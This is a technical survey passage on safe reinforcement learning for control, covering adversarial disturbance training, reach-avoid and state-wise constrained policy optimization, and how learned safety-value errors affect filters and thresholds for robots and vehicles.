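Safety versions therefore leave the bonus out of the target and apply it only to the actor. CrossSafe lowered α from 0.2 to 0.02 over the first 20,000 training steps, so its actor explored widely at first and then concentrated on the safest actions. The critic's estimate remains a margin in metres, but for an actor that still behaves somewhat randomly. When testing the filter, Tabbara and colleagues removed this randomness by using the centre of the actor's distribution instead of a random draw.

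### A second actor for the worst disturbance

The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists seven learning methods that need no model of the system, and five of them assume that nothing disturbs the system's motion. A controller trained only without disturbances may fail in wind or on ice.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, add a second actor that chooses the disturbance d within fixed limits. The controller maximises the worst margin and the disturbance minimises it:

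V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′)}

The order of the maximum and minimum lets the disturbance react to the controller's action, which makes the value more cautious. Both actors share one critic, Q(s,a,d). The controller is trained to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance to lower it, each with its own entropy bonus.

The ISAACS target uses the next state's margin, g(s′), while the pseudocode above uses g(s). The choice matters when γ is low. At γ = 0.9, the fatal acceleration from 22 m has a Q-value of +0.9 m with g(s) and −1.49 m with g(s′), so only g(s′) correctly marks the action as unsafe. At γ = 0.8, both versions wrongly mark it as safe.

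Training takes place in three stages:

1. SAC trains the controller without any disturbance.
2. The controller stays fixed while SAC trains the disturbance to defeat it.
3. Both actors and the critic train together. The critic and disturbance change at every step, but the controller changes only once every several steps, so the disturbance has time to adapt to it.

Two actors that learn only against each other can cycle through the same strategies, with the controller forgetting how to handle earlier disturbances. ISAACS therefore keeps a leaderboard of past controllers and disturbances. For each training episode, it samples a disturbance from the leaderboard, favouring those with high win rates. It periodically tests the current controller and disturbance against those on the leaderboard and removes the worst performers.

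Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, on a straight road with five obstacles. The problem is small enough for a grid solver to compute the true values, using about 91 million numbers. Over 400 starting states, the ISAACS controller stayed safe more often than SAC controllers trained without disturbances or with random ones. When trained against the strongest disturbances, it came close to the grid solution.

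The critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. Some of the false-unsafe errors may come from the limits of the learned controller, which failed to stay safe from 10.4% of the truly safe states when it faced the grid solver's disturbance. The learned disturbance was also imperfect, since in simulations against it the controller stayed safe from 12% of the states where it would fail in the true worst case.

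A poor controller actor makes the safety predictions too pessimistic, while a poor disturbance actor makes them too optimistic. Training only the controller further could therefore widen the gap between predicted and actual safety.

Hsu and colleagues also tested the trained networks as safety filters, starting from 395 states where the car's ordinary controller would fail but the safety controller would not. A filter that checked the sign of the critic kept 94% of runs safe. Raising its threshold from 0 to 0.05 prevented every failure in this test, but they had to find that threshold by hand. A second filter, which simulated the controller against the learned disturbance, kept 99% of runs safe. A third calculated every position that any permitted disturbance could produce over the next 50 steps, and kept all runs safe. It has a proof of safety over those 50 steps that does not rely on the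 critic or the learned disturbance being correct.

### What later versions changed

Even with a leaderboard, the three networks are not guaranteed to converge. To address this, *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a game in which the critic moves first, then the controller, then the disturbance. The disturbance has a higher learning rate than the controller, so it adapts faster.

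The larger change concerns the critic. An ordinary critic update treats both actors as fixed, although they will respond to the new estimates. Let ω, θ and ψ be the weights of the critic, controller and disturbance, and L the critic's error. MAGICS follows the total derivative

dL/dω = ∂L/∂ω + (∂θ*/∂ω)(∂L/∂θ) + (∂ψ*/∂ω)(∂L/∂ψ)

where θ* and ψ* are the weights that the actors would settle on for a given critic. The last two terms describe how a change in the critic would shift the actors, and how that shift would affect the critic's error. They require second derivatives of large networks. With SAC, this makes a training step about 10.5 times as expensive, or 1.8 times with an approximation.

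Wang and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the disturbance learns sufficiently faster than the controller, and the critic's learning rate shrinks faster than theirs. At such an equilibrium, no small change to the controller improves it once the disturbance has responded. A very different disturbance might still make the controller fail, so convergence is not evidence that the controller is safe.

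In simulations, Wang and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that used equal learning rates and with a version that kept the faster disturbance but left out the extra critic terms. These tests used ordinary rewards, so they evaluate the training scheme and provide little evidence about safety margins. In one test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while the disturbance pushed against it. The table shows how often each controller succeeded against the disturbance from MAGICS. A2C is an older actor-critic algorithm that learns only from fresh data.

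| Controller | A2C | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Faster disturbance only | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| Equal learning rates | 59.6% | 61.3% |

The faster disturbance alone produced a weaker controller than the baseline, so the gain seems to depend on the extra critic terms. The gain was also much smaller with SAC than with A2C. In a hardware test of the safety version, a four-legged robot withstood a person's tugs from several directions, while the baseline failed under weaker tugs.

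*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the disturbance actor both the state and the controller's action, as the order of moves in the equation implies. In ISAACS and MAGICS, the disturbance actor receives only the state. Including the action is useful for a filter, which must evaluate actions that the safety controller would never choose. For example, a push to the left may be harmless when a robot leans right but topple it when it leans left.

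After the main training, Oh and colleagues trained the disturbance further against controllers saved from several runs, to expose it to a wider range of actions. On a pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe set nearly matched the one from a grid solver. They then tested two filters on a simulated four-legged robot, using a disturbance that could push its body with a force of up to 50 newtons. A least-restrictive filter kept the robot safe in 38% of 50 trials, and a filter that limits how quickly the safety value may fall kept it safe in all 50. Only the second filter used the extra disturbance training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much that training contributed.

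### Reaching past a simulated person

A worst-case opponent can be a poor model of a person, who usually has their own goal and does not want a collision. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) studied a robot arm and a simulated human arm that reach for objects on the same table, which holds two mugs and two bottles. Neither the robot nor the simulated person knows which object the other is after. The person prefers a different kind of object from the robot's, so the robot can lead the person to choose a bottle by moving early towards a mug.

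SLIDE trains a robot actor and a human actor in the same way as ISAACS. The human actor still opposes the robot, but a prediction network limits it to movements that are plausible given the robot's plan. The robot's input has 39 variables, including these predictions and the positions of the arms. The task is a reach-avoid problem, so the robot cannot succeed just by keeping its distance.

Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 randomised trials per method. A trial counted as complete if the robot reached an object within 15 seconds.

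| Method | Collisions | Completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Simple energy-based controller | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Robust reach-avoid policy | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The energy-based controller corrects the robot's movements using a hand-designed measure of danger. It prevented about a third of the collisions, but the robot often failed to reach an object in time. The robust reach-avoid policy allows for any movement the human arm can physically make, and still avoided nearly all collisions. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the reach-avoid training, which the last three methods share.

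The predictions mainly saved time. SLIDE finished 0.7 seconds sooner on average than the robust policy, a clear difference over 1,000 trials. It had 19 collisions and the robust policy had 14, a difference small enough to be due to chance. SLIDE also took 61 hours to train, compared with 5 for the robust policy. Real people may react differently from the simulated person, whose rule for changing its mind also generated the data for the prediction network.

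SLIDE runs its learned policy directly, with no other controller proposing actions and no threshold on the critic's estimate. The critic affects the robot's behaviour only through training, where it has to rank better actions above worse ones.

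## Training for the worst-case margin with TRPO and PPO

TD3 and SAC learn from stored data and update the policy using the gradient of a critic's Q-values. TRPO and PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 and 2017, instead collect data with the current policy, make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, then discard the data and repeat. "Better than expected" normally refers to a sum of rewards, and the standard formulas rely on that sum in several places. A method can train for the worst margin either by rewriting those formulas or by expressing the worst margin as a sum so that they still apply.

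### Advantages and small policy changes

A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the actor's weights to raise its average score fastest. For a sum of rewards, it is proportional to the average of

∇log π(a|s) × A(s,a)

over the states and actions that the policy produces. The first factor is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely. The second is the *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

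Suppose the car is again 22 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the actor chooses with equal probability to brake, coast or accelerate for one second, then brakes fully. The Q-values are 12, 2 and −3.4 m, so this policy's V is their average, 3.5 m. The advantages are +8.5, −1.5 and −6.9 m, so a gradient step makes braking more likely.

The data come from the old policy, so they become misleading if the policy changes too much at once. TRPO limits the change explicitly. It maximises the average of ρA, where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, while keeping the average *KL divergence* between the old and new policies below a limit δ. The KL divergence is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. Raising the probability of braking from 33% to 40% and lowering that of acceleration to 27% gives a divergence of about 0.013, which is within a limit of 0.02.

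PPO replaces this limit with a simpler objective, the average of

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A}

where "clip" moves ρ to the nearest value in the given range. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a more likely braking action once its probability reaches 40%. This removes the incentive for a larger change but does not forbid one.

Both algorithms usually train a critic for V and estimate advantages from observed steps. After one step, the estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Estimates over longer stretches use more observed rewards and rely less on the critic. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) averages the estimates from stretches of every length k, with weights (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so a higher λ relies more on observed rewards and less on the critic. When the objective is a sum of rewards, this average simplifies to a discounted sum of one-step estimates, which is what standard code computes.

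### What goes wrong with a minimum

One-step errors no longer add up to the advantage over several steps. Suppose a car 2 m from a wall backs away to 10 m and then turns round, after which the critic expects it to come within 4 m of the wall. The critic's values for the three states are 2, 10 and 4 m. The worst margin over the whole stretch is still 2 m, which equals the critic's first value, so the first action has an advantage of zero. But the one-step errors are min{2, 10} − 2 = 0 and min{10, 4} − 10 = −6, so adding them gives the first action an advantage of −6 m.

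Randomness causes another problem. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an average of sums equals a sum of averages, but that maxima (or minima, with the sign used here) lack this property. They therefore define the value of a random policy one step at a time:

V(s) = average over a of min{g(s), V(s′)}

This equation is convenient for training, but its solution differs from the policy's average worst margin. For example, a car might pass an obstacle with 4 m to spare and then choose at random between two manoeuvres, with worst margins of 10 m and −2 m. The value just before the choice is the average of the two, 4 m, so the value at the obstacle is min{4, 4} = 4 m. But half the runs have a worst margin of 4 m and the other half crash with a worst margin of −2 m, so the average worst margin is 1 m.

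Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, prove that such a value never exceeds that of the best policy for the same discount, and call it conservative in this sense. The example fits their theorem because the best policy would choose the safe manoeuvre and also score 4 m. A positive value therefore shows that safe driving is possible, but the random policy may still crash. This gap between the value and the policy's behaviour closes as training removes the randomness from the actor.

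The gradient formula changes too. If the current margin is smaller than the value of the next state, later actions cannot affect the result, so their gradients drop out of the formula. Sharpless and colleagues derive the formula by treating the run as over once the next state's value no longer determines the result.

### Replacing the targets

Fisac and colleagues used policy-gradient methods as well as value learning in their 2019 simulations, so worst-margin training was never limited to Q-learning. To adapt GAE, one starts from the critic's estimate k steps ahead, y = V(s_{t+k}), and works backwards through the observed margins:

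y ← (1 − γ)g(s_i) + γ min{g(s_i), y}, for i = t + k − 1 down to t

The k-step advantage is then y − V(s_t), and the usual λ-weights average the advantages for different lengths. With γ close to 1, the car that backed away from the wall now gets the correct advantage of zero. Sharpless and colleagues use this kind of backward calculation in their version of PPO. (Their printed formula subtracts the value at the end of the stretch, which appears to be a mistake, because an advantage compares outcomes from the starting state.) Another proposal for PPO and TRPO draws the stretch length at random, but it was not tested with either algorithm.

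So and Fan want a controller that settles at a goal as well as staying safe, so they add a running cost l(s), which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. Their method, EFPPO, gives the actor a budget z for the total cost. With the sign converted, its value function is

V(s,z) = max over π of min{min over t of g(s_t), z − Σ l(s_t)}

This value is non-negative only if some policy stays safe and within the budget. The smallest budget with a non-negative value is therefore the lowest cost at which the system can reach the goal safely.

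The formula mixes a minimum with a sum, so neither of the usual Bellman equations fits. So and Fan solve this by making the remaining budget part of the state:

V(s,z) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′, z − l(s))}

If the car has a budget of 30 and incurs a cost of 10 in the current second, it enters the next state with a budget of 20. Training covers a range of budgets. The actor concentrates on the margin when the budget is large and on cost when it is small. Changing the units of cost can alter which of the two the actor improves first, but not whether the exact value is positive. So and Fan prefer a budget to a Lagrange multiplier partly because a growing multiplier also enlarges the gradients, which can destabilise training.

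So and Fan tested EFPPO in simulation on problems ranging from small examples to an F16 fighter jet with 17 state variables. The jet had to settle at a low altitude inside a corridor with walls and a ceiling, without hitting the ground. EFPPO matched or exceeded the safety of existing methods and improved stability performance tenfold, because its controllers could stabilise the system from a larger region of starting states.

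Staying at a target position is harder than reaching it. In a double-integrator example, a controller trained to reach a position as quickly as possible arrived first but then kept swinging back and forth through it, while a controller trained to stabilise there took longer to arrive but stayed.

### Staying safe after reaching the target

An ordinary reach-avoid value has a related weakness, because it ignores everything after arrival. Sharpless and colleagues' algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, addresses tasks in which the system must reach a target and avoid failure both before and afterwards. If ℓ(s) is positive inside the target, the value to maximise is

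min{max over t of ℓ(s_t), min over t of g(s_t)}

They prove that this can be solved in two steps. First, learn the ordinary safety value, V_safe(s), and then solve a reach-avoid problem with the stricter target min{ℓ(s), V_safe(s)}, so that arriving counts only if the system can stay safe from there.

Suppose the car has to come within 5 m of the wall, so ℓ = 5 − d. At 4 m from the wall, ℓ is 1 at any speed. At 5 m/s the car can still stop, because V_safe = 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 m, and the stricter target gives min{1, 1.5} = 1. At 10 m/s, V_safe is −6 m, so the stricter target gives −6 and the arrival counts as a failure.

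The best action can depend on the past. A car that has already reached the target should turn away from danger, while a car in the same position that has not reached it may need to keep going. In the theory, the state therefore also includes the best ℓ and the worst g so far. Sharpless and colleagues also consider tasks with two targets, where the value is the smaller of the two best target scores.

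DOHJ-PPO trains the networks for the two steps at the same time. The safety actor starts its training episodes from states that the main actor has visited. Otherwise it might retreat to a safe region, and its critic would learn little about the states that matter for the task. Without these shared starting states, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard baselines.

The tests used four simulated systems: a one-legged hopper, an F16, a robot from the Safety Gym benchmark and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The F16, for example, had to fly through a vertical plane and then turn before hitting a wall 500 distance units beyond it. Across 1,000 runs per task, DOHJ-PPO ranked first or second in success rate on every task against ten other methods. Most of the others often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both.

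Sharpless and colleagues also ran tests with random disturbances added to HalfCheetah's motion. On the reach-and-stay-safe task, DOHJ-PPO's peak success was 8–22% above the next best method up to moderate noise, but at the highest noise level all methods did equally badly. With two targets, its lead exceeded 30% at all but one noise level, where it was above 15%. These figures come from the best learning curve of three training runs, so a typical run might do worse. The proof covers randomness only in the policy, and Sharpless and colleagues say guarantees for random motion need more work.

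### Turning the worst cost into a sum

Another approach leaves the gradient and advantage formulas alone. It adds the worst cost so far, M, to the state and charges the policy only when a new cost exceeds it:

D = max{cost − M, 0}

After each step, M rises by D. For costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5, starting from M = 0, the charges are:

| Step | Cost | M before the step | Charge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
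| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The charges add up to 5, the largest cost. M has to be part of the state because the charge for a given cost depends on it. A cost of 2 would have added 2 at the first step, but it adds nothing at the third.

The sum must also be undiscounted. With γ = 0.9, the charges would add up to about 4.3, and the total would depend on when the worst moment occurred. The method therefore applies only to runs with a fixed maximum length, but it avoids the false-safe bias that discounting introduces into worst-margin values.

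Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, build a version of TRPO on this idea, known as SCPO. It maximises the usual reward advantage subject to two limits. The average KL divergence must stay below δ, and the charges must satisfy

J_D(old policy) + expected change + 2(H + 1)ε_D√(δ/2) ≤ w

Here J_D is the average worst cost per run, w is its limit and H is the maximum number of steps. The expected change is calculated from the charge advantages, using the old policy's data. The last term allows for the new policy visiting different states from the old one, and ε_D is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average charge advantage.

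If an update satisfies these conditions exactly, the new policy's average worst cost is at most w. But, as with a budget for expected cost, a low average can still allow rare disasters. Practical updates also use sampled data and simplified versions of the conditions, so even the average can exceed w. When no update appears to satisfy the limit, SCPO takes a recovery step that only tries to reduce the cost.

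The safety allowance can be large in principle. It is about 200 times ε_D with the 1,000 steps and δ = 0.02 used in the experiments. But in one test, the estimated bound was only about 0.001 above the true average worst cost, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The two estimates overlapped early in training, before the bound settled above the true value.

Another difficulty is that most of the critic's training targets are zero, because the cost increments are zero after the worst moment. Zhao and colleagues discard enough of the zero targets to balance them with the non-zero ones. On a drone task, this increased the reward and brought the cost close to zero.

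### How SCPO performed

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with the cost limit set to zero. In most tasks, the hazards were circular or spherical zones, and the cost was the robot's depth inside the zone. In the other tasks, touching a pillar gave a cost of 1. The table shows the average total cost per episode at the end of training. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) is an earlier method that limits the expected total cost.

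| Task | TRPO | CPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 danger zones | 0.541 | 0.294 | 0.143 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.481 | 0.566 | 0.259 |
| Drone, 8 danger zones | 0.456 | 0.694 | 0.048 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 danger zones | 0.187 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Two-legged walker, 8 danger zones | 0.327 | 0.178 | 0.055 |

SCPO's reward was within 3% of TRPO's on four of these tasks and 7% lower on the task with pillars. On the 14 tasks with full numerical results, SCPO always had the lowest cost per step, and it had the lowest total cost per episode on 12. On the other two, both drone tasks, a method that corrects each action before the robot takes it had a lower total cost. SCPO also had a higher total cost than several other methods on a humanoid task, because its longer detours around hazards took more steps.

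The results average only two training runs per task and report total cost, whereas SCPO limits the worst cost. Zhao and colleagues plotted the worst cost separately for the four-legged robot and the walker. None of the totals in the table is zero, and the researchers recommend adding an explicit safety monitor in any safety-critical use.

SCPO's cost critic, like a critic that estimates expected crash cost, does not rank safe paths by their safety margins. This is because the cost is zero everywhere outside a danger zone, not because the method uses a running maximum. A designer could preserve the differences in margin between safe paths by using −g(s) as the cost and letting the first charge equal the first cost.

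### Limiting the spread as well as the average

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend SCPO to make rare but severe failures less likely. Their algorithm, ASCPO, requires

average worst cost + k × variance of the worst cost ≤ w

The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, so a policy with occasional disasters has high variance. A larger k makes the requirement stricter.

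Part of the variance comes from chance within runs that begin in the same state, and the rest comes from differences between starting states. ASCPO estimates an upper bound for each part from the old policy's data. Because ASCPO uses a sum of charges, Zhao and colleagues could derive the bounds with existing theory for sums. They say they know of no comparable bounds for methods that learn the maximum directly.

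The probability that a run's worst cost stays below the left-hand side is at least

1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy could have. If the average is 0.1, the variance is 0.04 and k is 10, the left-hand side is 0.5. Taking ψ to be 0.04 as well, at least 80% of runs stay below it. If both variances fall to 0.01, the left-hand side drops to 0.2, but the guaranteed share drops to 50%. A fixed k therefore gives a weaker guarantee as outcomes become more consistent.

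The right k also depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the average by 100 and the variance by 10,000, so k has to be 100 times smaller to keep the same requirement. If the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) were used instead, k = 2 would guarantee 80% whatever the spread or the units.

Zhao and colleagues report that, in simulated robot locomotion, ASCPO handled limits on the cost at each step significantly better than existing methods while still achieving high rewards. Its guarantee covers only a chosen share of runs, so some runs can still fail.

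### What advantage normalisation removes

Many PPO implementations normalise advantages before updating the actor by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. For the car, advantages of 8.5, −1.5 and −6.9 m become about 1.33, −0.24 and −1.09. Adding 5 m to all three, or expressing them in centimetres, gives the same result. Even without normalisation, multiplying all the advantages by the same positive constant would not change TRPO's exact update, because the KL limit determines how far the policy moves. In PPO, normalisation also keeps the units of the margin from changing the balance between the advantages and an entropy bonus.

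Errors that differ between states remain. If the critic's value is 10 m too high only for the state that follows acceleration, then accelerating appears to have a Q-value of 6.6 m, above the 2 m for coasting, and no common shift or scaling can restore the right order. An error in the value of the starting state is less serious because it changes the advantages of all actions there equally. Its effects on the gradient cancel out with enough data but add noise in a small batch.

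Taking a minimum can also hide the difference between two actions when the critic overrates their next states by the same amount. Suppose the present margin is 5 m and two actions lead to states with values of 3 m and 8 m. The minimum gives Q-values of 3 m and 5 m. If the critic overrates both next states by 4 m, both Q-values become 5 m, and the actor is no longer trained to prefer the safer action. This cannot happen with a sum of rewards, because adding a constant to every next value raises all the Q-values equally.

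Normalisation changes only the numbers that train the actor, so any common error remains in the critic's own estimates.

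## When the order of the values is enough and when their size matters

An actor has to pick the safest action, while a filter has to check whether a given action is safe enough. Chen and colleagues touch on this difference at the end of their paper on humanoid safety values, where they suggest using their critic inside TD3 or SAC. They write that in earlier actor-critic work such as SLIDE, "value functions need only be correct up to a partial order", whereas actor-critics that maximise safety rely on accurate scales to judge which actions are feasible. A partial order ranks only some pairs, and the pairs that matter for an actor are actions available in the same state.

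Chen and colleagues did not test this remark experimentally, since they evaluated only fixed policies. Their distinction is also slightly inaccurate, because SLIDE's actor maximises a worst-case value too, and maximising requires only the order of the values. The scale matters when a system compares a value with a fixed number, so its importance depends on how the system uses its critic.

### Choosing the best action

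In the earlier example, the car is 22 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the Q-values are 12 m for braking, 2 m for coasting and −3.4 m for accelerating. An actor that picks the action with the highest Q-value will brake. It will still brake if an error adds 4 m to all three values, subtracts 4 m from them or halves them. Its choice stays the same under any *increasing transformation*, meaning any rule that turns larger values into larger results. The rule can even differ from state to state, because the actor only compares actions within the same state.

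Earlier reinforcement learning methods have used this freedom. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) learns the ranking of actions rather than their absolute values. The update rules in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) keep the best action best but change the values to widen its lead over the others. Experiments in the same paper showed that this lead is central to how well a greedy policy performs when the values are approximate.

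The size of the lead matters because a network's errors can reverse a close ranking. The function tanh, an increasing transformation that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, turns the car's values into 1.000, 0.964 and −0.998. Braking is still the best action, but its lead over coasting is now 0.036, so an error of 0.04 could reverse their order.

Squeezed values also make a continuous actor harder to train, because the actor learns from the slope of the critic's estimate. Tanh keeps the values in order, but at a value of 12 it shrinks that slope to less than a billionth of its original size, leaving the actor almost nothing to learn from.

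Even in principle, SAC depends on the size of the values as well as their order, because its ideal action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/α). At a temperature α of 5 m, halving the values lowers the probability of braking from 85% to 63% and raises the probability of accelerating from 4% to 14%. A version of SAC that adjusts α to keep the entropy at a set level would compensate, because the probabilities depend only on the ratio Q/α.

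Adding 4 m to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exp(Q/α) by the same factor. This holds only if all actions share one temperature. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses an update in which each action has its own weight, and adding the same constant to every value changes the result of that update.

### The least-restrictive filter

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that intervenes if and only if the proposed action would immediately take the system out of the safe set. With exact values, the least-restrictive filter does this by substituting the safest action for any action with a negative Q-value.

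*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a direct and a lookahead version of the filter for a humanoid robot. In the direct version, the critic evaluates the proposed velocity command in the current state. In the lookahead version, a learned model predicts the next state, and the filter uses the highest Q-value of any action in that state.

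The two versions give the same sign when the values are exact and undiscounted, but discounting can make the signs differ. At γ = 0.9, only the lookahead version would stop the car from accelerating, but that version depends on the model predicting the next state correctly.

*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the version that tests only the current state's value. All three versions switch abruptly. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) notes that this can cause undesirable interventions, which some filters soften by limiting how fast the value may fall.

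The sign test still works after any change that keeps every sign correct, even if the order changes. If the critic rated braking at 1 m and coasting at 100 m, the filter would still reject acceleration and replace it with coasting, which is worse than braking but still safe. A car that starts in the safe set therefore stays there. Once a disturbance or an earlier mistake has pushed it out, every value is negative, so the order is needed again to tell which action would do the least damage.

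Adding a constant does change signs. With 4 m added, the car's values become 16, 6 and 0.6 m, so the filter allows acceleration. The filter doesn't correct the mistake a second later, because full braking then has a true value of −3.4 m but the critic's value is still 0.6 m. Both values stay the same at every later step, so braking still counts as safe until the car hits the wall.

Subtracting 4 m gives 8, −2 and −7.4 m. The filter now rejects coasting, even though coasting is safe. This error wastes time but does not cause a crash.

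Halving the values does not affect the sign test, but many filters require more than a positive value. Suppose an engineer wants a buffer of 1.5 m to allow for sensor errors. Coasting has a true value of 2 m and should pass, but its halved value of 1 m fails. Doubling the values would be more dangerous, because an action that leaves only 0.8 m would appear to leave 1.6 m and would pass. The values need to be accurate only near the buffer, since reporting 12 m as 50 m changes no decision.

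A buffer also protects against some errors. With 4 m added, acceleration has a value of 0.6 m, which passes the sign test but falls short of the 1.5 m buffer.

| Use of the values | Changes it tolerates | 4 m added | 4 m subtracted | Halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest value | Any increasing transformation within a state | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| SAC's probabilities (α = 5 m) | Adding a constant within a state | Unchanged | Unchanged | Acceleration rises from 4% to 14% |
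| Test against zero | Any change that keeps the signs | Allows acceleration | Rejects coasting | Correct |
| Test against a 1.5 m buffer | Any change that keeps values on their side of 1.5 m | Correct here | Rejects coasting | Rejects coasting |

### Size during training

Even a critic that only has to rank actions needs the right scale while it is learning. Its target is

(1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), V(s′)}

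which combines an estimate, V(s′), with a measured margin, g(s). The two must be on the same scale.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the car accelerates from 22 m. With the true next value of −3.4 m, the target is 2.2 − 3.06 = −0.86 m, which correctly marks the action as unsafe. If the critic halves the next value to −1.7 m, its sign is still correct, but the target becomes 2.2 − 1.53 = +0.67 m, which wrongly marks the action as safe.

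Distorting the values can also spoil their order. If two actions have different next values, doubling them can push both above g(s), and taking the minimum then reduces both to g(s), as a common error of 4 m did in the PPO example. An estimate that is good enough for choosing an action now can therefore be a poor target for the next round of training.

### Moving the threshold instead

A filter doesn't have to compare values with zero, so an engineer can correct for errors in their size by changing the threshold. If every value is 4 m too high, the engineer can set the threshold at 4 m. If every value is half its true size, a threshold of 0.75 m enforces a buffer of 1.5 m. This works for any increasing transformation of the values, as long as it is the same in every state.

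Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, prove a related result for the discounted safety equation. Suppose one critic learns from the margin g and another from the stricter margin g − δ, where δ is a constant. The exact solutions then differ by the same constant:

V_δ(s) = V(s) − δ

Subtracting δ from both g(s) and V(s′) in the target lowers the maximum over actions by δ, and the minimum too. The two terms of the target therefore fall by (1 − γ)δ and γδ, which add up to δ. So V − δ solves the stricter equation, and it is the only solution because the update is a contraction. Testing V against δ therefore gives the same safe set as retraining with the stricter margin and testing against zero.

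This is useful when nobody knows the right threshold before training. In AnySafe, a user shows the robot an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects in a forbidden part of a table. The margin measures how much the current situation differs from that image, using a similarity score with no physical unit. To interpret the score, Agrawal and colleagues labelled pairs of images as similar or not, then chose the threshold at which nearly all the similar pairs were classified as similar.

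One simulation used a single trained filter with three thresholds, which stood for keeping a car at least 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m from a chosen point. With a small extra margin added to each threshold, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively. The filter classified 92% to 94% of states correctly, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. One set of values therefore supported three safety requirements, even though the values had no natural scale.

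However, the theorem covers less than the objection requires. It describes how the exact solution changes when a designer shifts the margin. It does not show that a network's errors, which are departures from that solution, are the same everywhere. Agrawal and colleagues say they assume the approximation errors are marginal when they apply the calibrated threshold to a learned value.

### Errors that differ between states

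Suppose the critic rates every action 4 m too high in one state and 4 m too low in another. In the first state, an acceleration with a true value of −3.4 m appears as 0.6 m. In the second, a safe action with a true value of 2 m appears as −2 m. Rejecting the first action requires a threshold above 0.6 m, but allowing the second requires one no higher than −2 m, so no single threshold can do both. A greedy actor would still choose the best action in each state, because the critic ranks the actions within each state correctly.

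The claim by Chen and colleagues therefore holds in a modified form. An actor needs only a ranking of the actions within each state. A filter can also work with a distorted scale if all feasible actions score higher than all infeasible ones across all the states it encounters, and if the engineer knows where to set the threshold. Values in true metres meet both conditions automatically, and also let the engineer set a buffer in metres.

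Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, argue that learned errors do vary in this way. They expect a learned value function to be less accurate in parts of the state space that the training data cover poorly, "making fixed thresholds unreliable". Their filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold as it runs. After each step, it compares the Q-value it had relied on with the target it can compute from the next observation. It then raises the threshold by an allowance q, based on how far past Q-values exceeded their targets. If the allowance proves too small too often, q goes up. The proposed action passes if

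Q(s,a) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ)g(s)

where ε is the smallest value that the next state should have.

Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold of ε on a simulated car that steers using images. They counted the steps, out of about 600 per run, on which the learned value was below ε. Under the training conditions, the average was 1.2 with the fixed threshold and zero with ACoFi. ACoFi also reduced the average from 3.8 to 2.0 when they randomly varied the car's speed, and from 4.8 to 1.7 when they varied the steering. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the fixed threshold led to 140 steps with an unsafe value, against 20 to 54 for ACoFi, depending on its settings. Both filters cut the number of goals reached from 5.9 per run to about one.

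These results show that a better threshold helps, but adaptation may not explain all of the improvement. ACoFi's threshold includes the term (1 − γ)g(s), which removes the current margin that discounting mixes into Q, and the fixed threshold does not. With γ = 0.98 and an obstacle 10 m away, this term adds 0.2 to the threshold, twice the fixed threshold of 0.1 in the first task. A fairer comparison would have given both filters the same correction.

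These tests also use the learned value to judge safety, so they miss errors that the value shares with its own targets. If every value is 4 m too high, the Q-value is 4 m too high, and the target is nearly as far off because it contains the next value. At γ = 0.98, the two errors differ by only 0.08 m, so ACoFi would barely react to the error that let the car drive into the wall.

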